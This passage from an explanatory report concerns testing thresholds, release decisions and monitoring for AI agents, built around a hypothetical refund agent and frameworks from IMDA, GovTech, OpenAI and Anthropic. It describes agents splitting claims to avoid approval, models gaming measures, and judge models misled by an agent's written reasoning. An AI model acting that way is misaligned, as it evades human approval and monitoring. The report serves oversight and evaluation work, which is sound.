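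The scheme is easy to copy, but Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. Resetting a password again doesn't undo what an intruder read in the meantime. The shop should judge whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

IMDA says what to test but sets no pass marks. MDDI announced in January that IMDA was also preparing guidelines for testing agents. Khoo and colleagues similarly complain that the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, offer principles and general guidance but no analysis of specific technical measures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is addressed to the companies that develop them. An organisation that only deploys an agent therefore has to set most of its own pass marks.

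### Thresholds in developers' own policies

Large developers use measured capabilities as triggers for action. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. For each, OpenAI describes how severe harm might occur and sets a capability threshold that tests are meant to detect. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a model with Critical capability could create new ones.

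Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar purpose. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that this version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate.

| | What it specifies | Who measures | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech's framework | Risks and controls for each capability | The development team, with a central team checking | The organisation applies the listed controls |
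| IMDA's framework | Limits, approval points, tests and alerts, without pass marks | The organisation that deploys the agent | Review, pause or shutdown, depending on the risk |
| OpenAI's framework | High and Critical levels in three areas | OpenAI, whose internal advisory group assesses the safeguards | Safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical |
| Anthropic's policy | Safety roadmaps and risk reports | Anthropic, with some outside review | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor |

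The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations but doesn't take the final decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version of the framework because it generally didn't state how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked, and hadn't yet specified what to do at the Critical level.

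The second gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. In September the company confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing the model, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group.

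OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was over the threshold, which was sensible because tests can rarely show that an ability is absent. The measurement clearly changed what the company did, but OpenAI seems to have been still working out parts of its response afterwards, whereas a bridge owner knows in advance what sign to put up.

Competition can weaken these limits. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's revised policy also makes a pause depend partly on the company's lead over its rivals. The consequence of crossing a limit then depends on competitors, which the test doesn't measure, although a company may reasonably argue that stopping alone achieves little when others continue.

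These thresholds are of little help to the shop, because a model far below every threshold for catastrophic harm can still refund the wrong customer. Long-range autonomy is the subject closest to the shop's concerns, but it was only a research area in OpenAI's 2025 update, with no High or Critical level.

### The refund agent from requirement to release

The shop can combine GovTech's register with the measurements described earlier. The table gives one requirement for each of the three abilities, with illustrative numbers. A real shop would need more, including one for keeping information that a customer hasn't asked it to delete.

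| | Memory | Planning | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reveals or uses a deleted fact after at most 1% of deletion requests | Splits at most 0.1% of claims above $100 to avoid approval | Wrongly decides at most 2% of the claims it settles alone |
| Test | 300 invented customers with different histories | 3,000 different claims, with no payment limits in the test copy | 1,000 new claims that two members of staff have already decided |
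| Pass mark | No failures | No failures | At most 12 errors |
| Control | Software deletes linked notes and rebuilds summaries | Payment code adds up refunds per customer and holds any that take the total above $100 | Payment code enforces a daily total, and staff can cancel pending refunds |
| Events that force a retest | New model, search method or summary software; store outgrows its tested size | New model, planning prompt or payment tool | New model, refund policy or tool; a different mix of claims |

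The first two pass marks follow from the bound after zero failures. The third allows some errors. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make 20 errors in 1,000 claims on average, and 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 2%, if the claims are independent and resemble real ones.

Good agents can fail these tests too. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail the third test about one time in five. An agent that leaks a deleted fact after 0.1% of requests would fail the memory test about a quarter of the time, because one leak in 300 is enough to fail. The shop can reduce these false alarms by running more tests and allowing a few failures, but someone has to read each memory test carefully.

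The planning test removes the payment limits to show what the agent would do without them, so the shop has to test the limits separately. It sends two $90 refunds to the same customer and checks that the software holds the second. This takes a few dozen runs, including some with simultaneous requests. If the limit works, the shop might accept 300 planning tests instead of 3,000, because an attempt to split a refund would waste some staff time but lose little money.

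Passing the tests is not enough to justify releasing the agent. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 testing practices for military use, separate the claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects them. For the shop, the claim is that the error rate in live use is below 2%, and the evidence is 12 errors in 1,000. The argument is that the live agent has the same model, prompt, tools and memory as the tested one, and that customers submit claims like those in the tests. They consider the argument the weak point for agents. A team can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

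They also separate testing from the decision to release, which has to be based on cost, schedule and need as well as the test results. In the shop, the head of customer service might make that decision, and the finance director could veto a release. Whoever signs should see the failed tests and the assumptions as well as the final score.

### Ten thousand tasks a day

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, and that these include 4,000 small claims it settles alone, 200 claims above $100 and 50 deletion requests. An agent that only just met the three requirements would produce:

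- 4,000 × 2% = 80 wrong decisions a day
- 200 × 0.1% = 0.2 split claims a day, or one every five days
- 50 × 1% = 0.5 leaks of deleted facts a day, or one every two days

Eighty wrong decisions a day may be too many. If half of them overpay a customer by $40, the shop loses $1,600 a day, or about $584,000 a year. It could require an error rate below 1%, which would lower the pass mark for 1,000 claims to four errors. It could also have staff check more claims, but that soon gets expensive, and people who approve requests all day become careless. At two minutes each, 200 approvals a day take less than seven hours, while 2,000 would take about 67 hours, the work of roughly nine people.

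Releasing the agent gradually limits the damage from faults the tests missed. IMDA suggests starting with a few users, a few tools or low-risk systems. GovTech first gave AI coding assistants to its own employees, barred them from connecting outside tools, and kept them away from critical systems. Meanwhile, it built central logging before extending access to other agencies.

In a full release, a fault that affects 1% of the shop's tasks would cause about 100 failures on the first day. If the agent starts with 1% of the traffic, the same fault would cause about one failure a day, and the shop would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three days, provided it can recognise the failures. Three days of full traffic provide 30,000 tasks, ten times as many as the largest test in the table, so live use soon becomes the better source of evidence about rare faults.

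### When an approval lapses

The shop approved a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and stored memory. If any of these changes, the test result applies to a system that is no longer running. Even one new sentence in the prompt, such as "be generous to loyal customers", may raise the number of unjustified refunds.

IMDA recommends a review when the model, tools, business or law changes, or when performance gets worse. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as small edits to a prompt, and a full review for a new model. This saves work, but the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. For example, changing two memory settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games.

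The shop could instead run a short check after every change and use the result to decide how much more testing it needs. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of claims wrong and the check contains 300 claims, so it should make about three errors. If the shop orders a full retest at eight or more errors, an unchanged agent will trigger one about 1% of the time, and the check will miss an agent whose error rate has risen to 4% about 9% of the time. The check is far too small to detect a change in how often the agent splits claims, so a new model still needs the full planning test.

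Any such comparison has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Richard and colleagues recommend measuring this variation first, by repeating tasks with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They cite research in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the differences between repeated runs. Without a baseline, the shop might retest because of a chance difference or dismiss a real change as noise.

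Stored memory is the hardest case. Richard and colleagues point out that ordinary software testing starts with a declared release and has no established way to renew the evidence for a system that changes without a new release. Freezing the memory would solve this, but the agent would then not retain new complaints. They propose setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The shop's approval could lapse after 90 days or when the memory store has doubled in size, whichever comes first. These limits are arbitrary starting points, and the shop should tighten them if retests keep finding changes.

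The developer may also update a rented model without the shop noticing. The shop should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the developer withdraws it. Running the 300-claim check every week gives some protection if the developer provides neither.

### What to record after release

Monitoring has to show whether the agent still meets its requirements and, if it doesn't, what changed. For each task, the shop needs to record:

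- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and permissions
- the notes and documents the agent read, with their sources and dates
- every action it requested, including those the software blocked
- who approved an action, what they saw and how long they took
- the outcome, such as a complaint or a reversed refund

Suppose the agent approves a $90 claim for a kettle that the shop never sold. If the record includes the tool results and the model's replies, engineers can replay the run and find where it went wrong. They can then remove one note at a time and rerun the agent to see which note influenced the decision. Richard and colleagues report that few systems in use record the origin of each note when the agent saves it, and nobody can reliably reconstruct this later. A replay reproduces only the recorded case, so it can't show how often the same mistake will happen.

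Nobody can read 10,000 records a day. If ten of them contain a serious error and staff read 100 at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Software could flag suspicious records, such as repeated refunds to one account or attempts to use a forbidden tool. If it narrows the search to 1,000 records that include all ten errors, reading 100 of those at random raises the chance to about 65%.

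A second model can help select cases, but it needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of models used as judges by up to 90%. A model that judges refunds should therefore check the order and the payment rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

IMDA advises deciding in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should stop the agent until someone has looked at it. If the approval system fails or no reviewer is available, the software should refuse the action. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change requests and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is ambiguous by itself, so the shop still needs to test its reviewers with made-up claims.

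IMDA wants records of failures to be impossible to delete. The shop can still erase a customer's medical details at her request if the permanent log holds only reference numbers and the personal text is stored separately. Engineers can no longer replay her case completely after the erasure, but that seems a reasonable trade-off.

### What developers disclose about safety tests

The shop could save some of this work if developers published good evidence about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers disclose about 30 widely used or commercially important agents, chosen from 95 candidates and available by the end of 2025: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety and evaluation.

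The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than only the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks.

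The platforms a shop is most likely to buy had the largest share of empty safety entries, at two-thirds, compared with 44% for chat products. An outside firm had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Breeze also had certificates for data security and privacy, which are useful but don't measure how often an agent makes a wrong decision.

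The index measures disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, so an empty entry may mean a developer tested its agent and kept the results private. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The sample also favours large companies and popular products, and its figures describe the end of 2025. A shop can still use the eight safety entries as questions for a supplier. If the supplier won't answer them even in confidence, the shop should restrict the agent's access or choose another agent.

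### Outside auditors

In 2026, several developers promised more outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

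In its November investigation of Anthropic, described earlier, METR used such access to produce an estimate that outsiders can't work out from a benchmark score. Readers still had to take some of METR's conclusions about risk on trust.

An auditor can be independent of the development team and still depend on the company for fees and access. A company that chooses its auditor, sets the questions and controls publication can avoid many of the embarrassing findings that make an audit useful. The auditor should at least be able to choose some tests without warning the company, see failed attempts and publish its disagreements. The shop can do this on a small scale by hiring an outside firm to write claims that the shop's product team has never seen.

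### Gaming and paperwork

A common objection is that people, and sometimes models, will try to score well on a measure and neglect its purpose. A product team with a release deadline can edit the prompt until the agent passes a familiar set of claims. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has about a 4% chance of passing the shop's third test, but if the team can run the test ten times, with fresh claims each time, and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 32%.

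An honest team can also produce useless paperwork. It could fill in 38 register entries and apply 17 controls without checking whether the agent can reach the payment system by another route. Staufer and colleagues see a mild form of "safety-washing" among developers, who publish general safety frameworks but disclose little of the evidence needed to judge the risk.

Some parts of the system are much harder to game than others. A daily limit in the payment code works even if the risk register is made up. Money lost to wrong refunds is also harder to disguise than a test score, although somebody has to find the wrong refunds first. The shop can register each test before running it, keep every result, replace the test claims regularly and have people who gain nothing from a release write them. These steps cost little compared with losing $1,600 a day.

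Without targets, the team would still be under pressure. A manager facing the same deadline would decide by impression, and nobody could later show that the decision was wrong. A pass mark written down in advance at least gives a worried employee a standard to cite.

The objection is stronger against a developer that sets its own threshold, runs its own test, loses revenue if the model crosses the limit and may revise the policy afterwards. OpenAI's response to Astra, and its reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, suggest that internal limits can hold back a product. But outsiders can't tell from the cases a company discloses how many failed tests led to a second attempt or a new threshold. Auditors would need the full record of attempts to find out.
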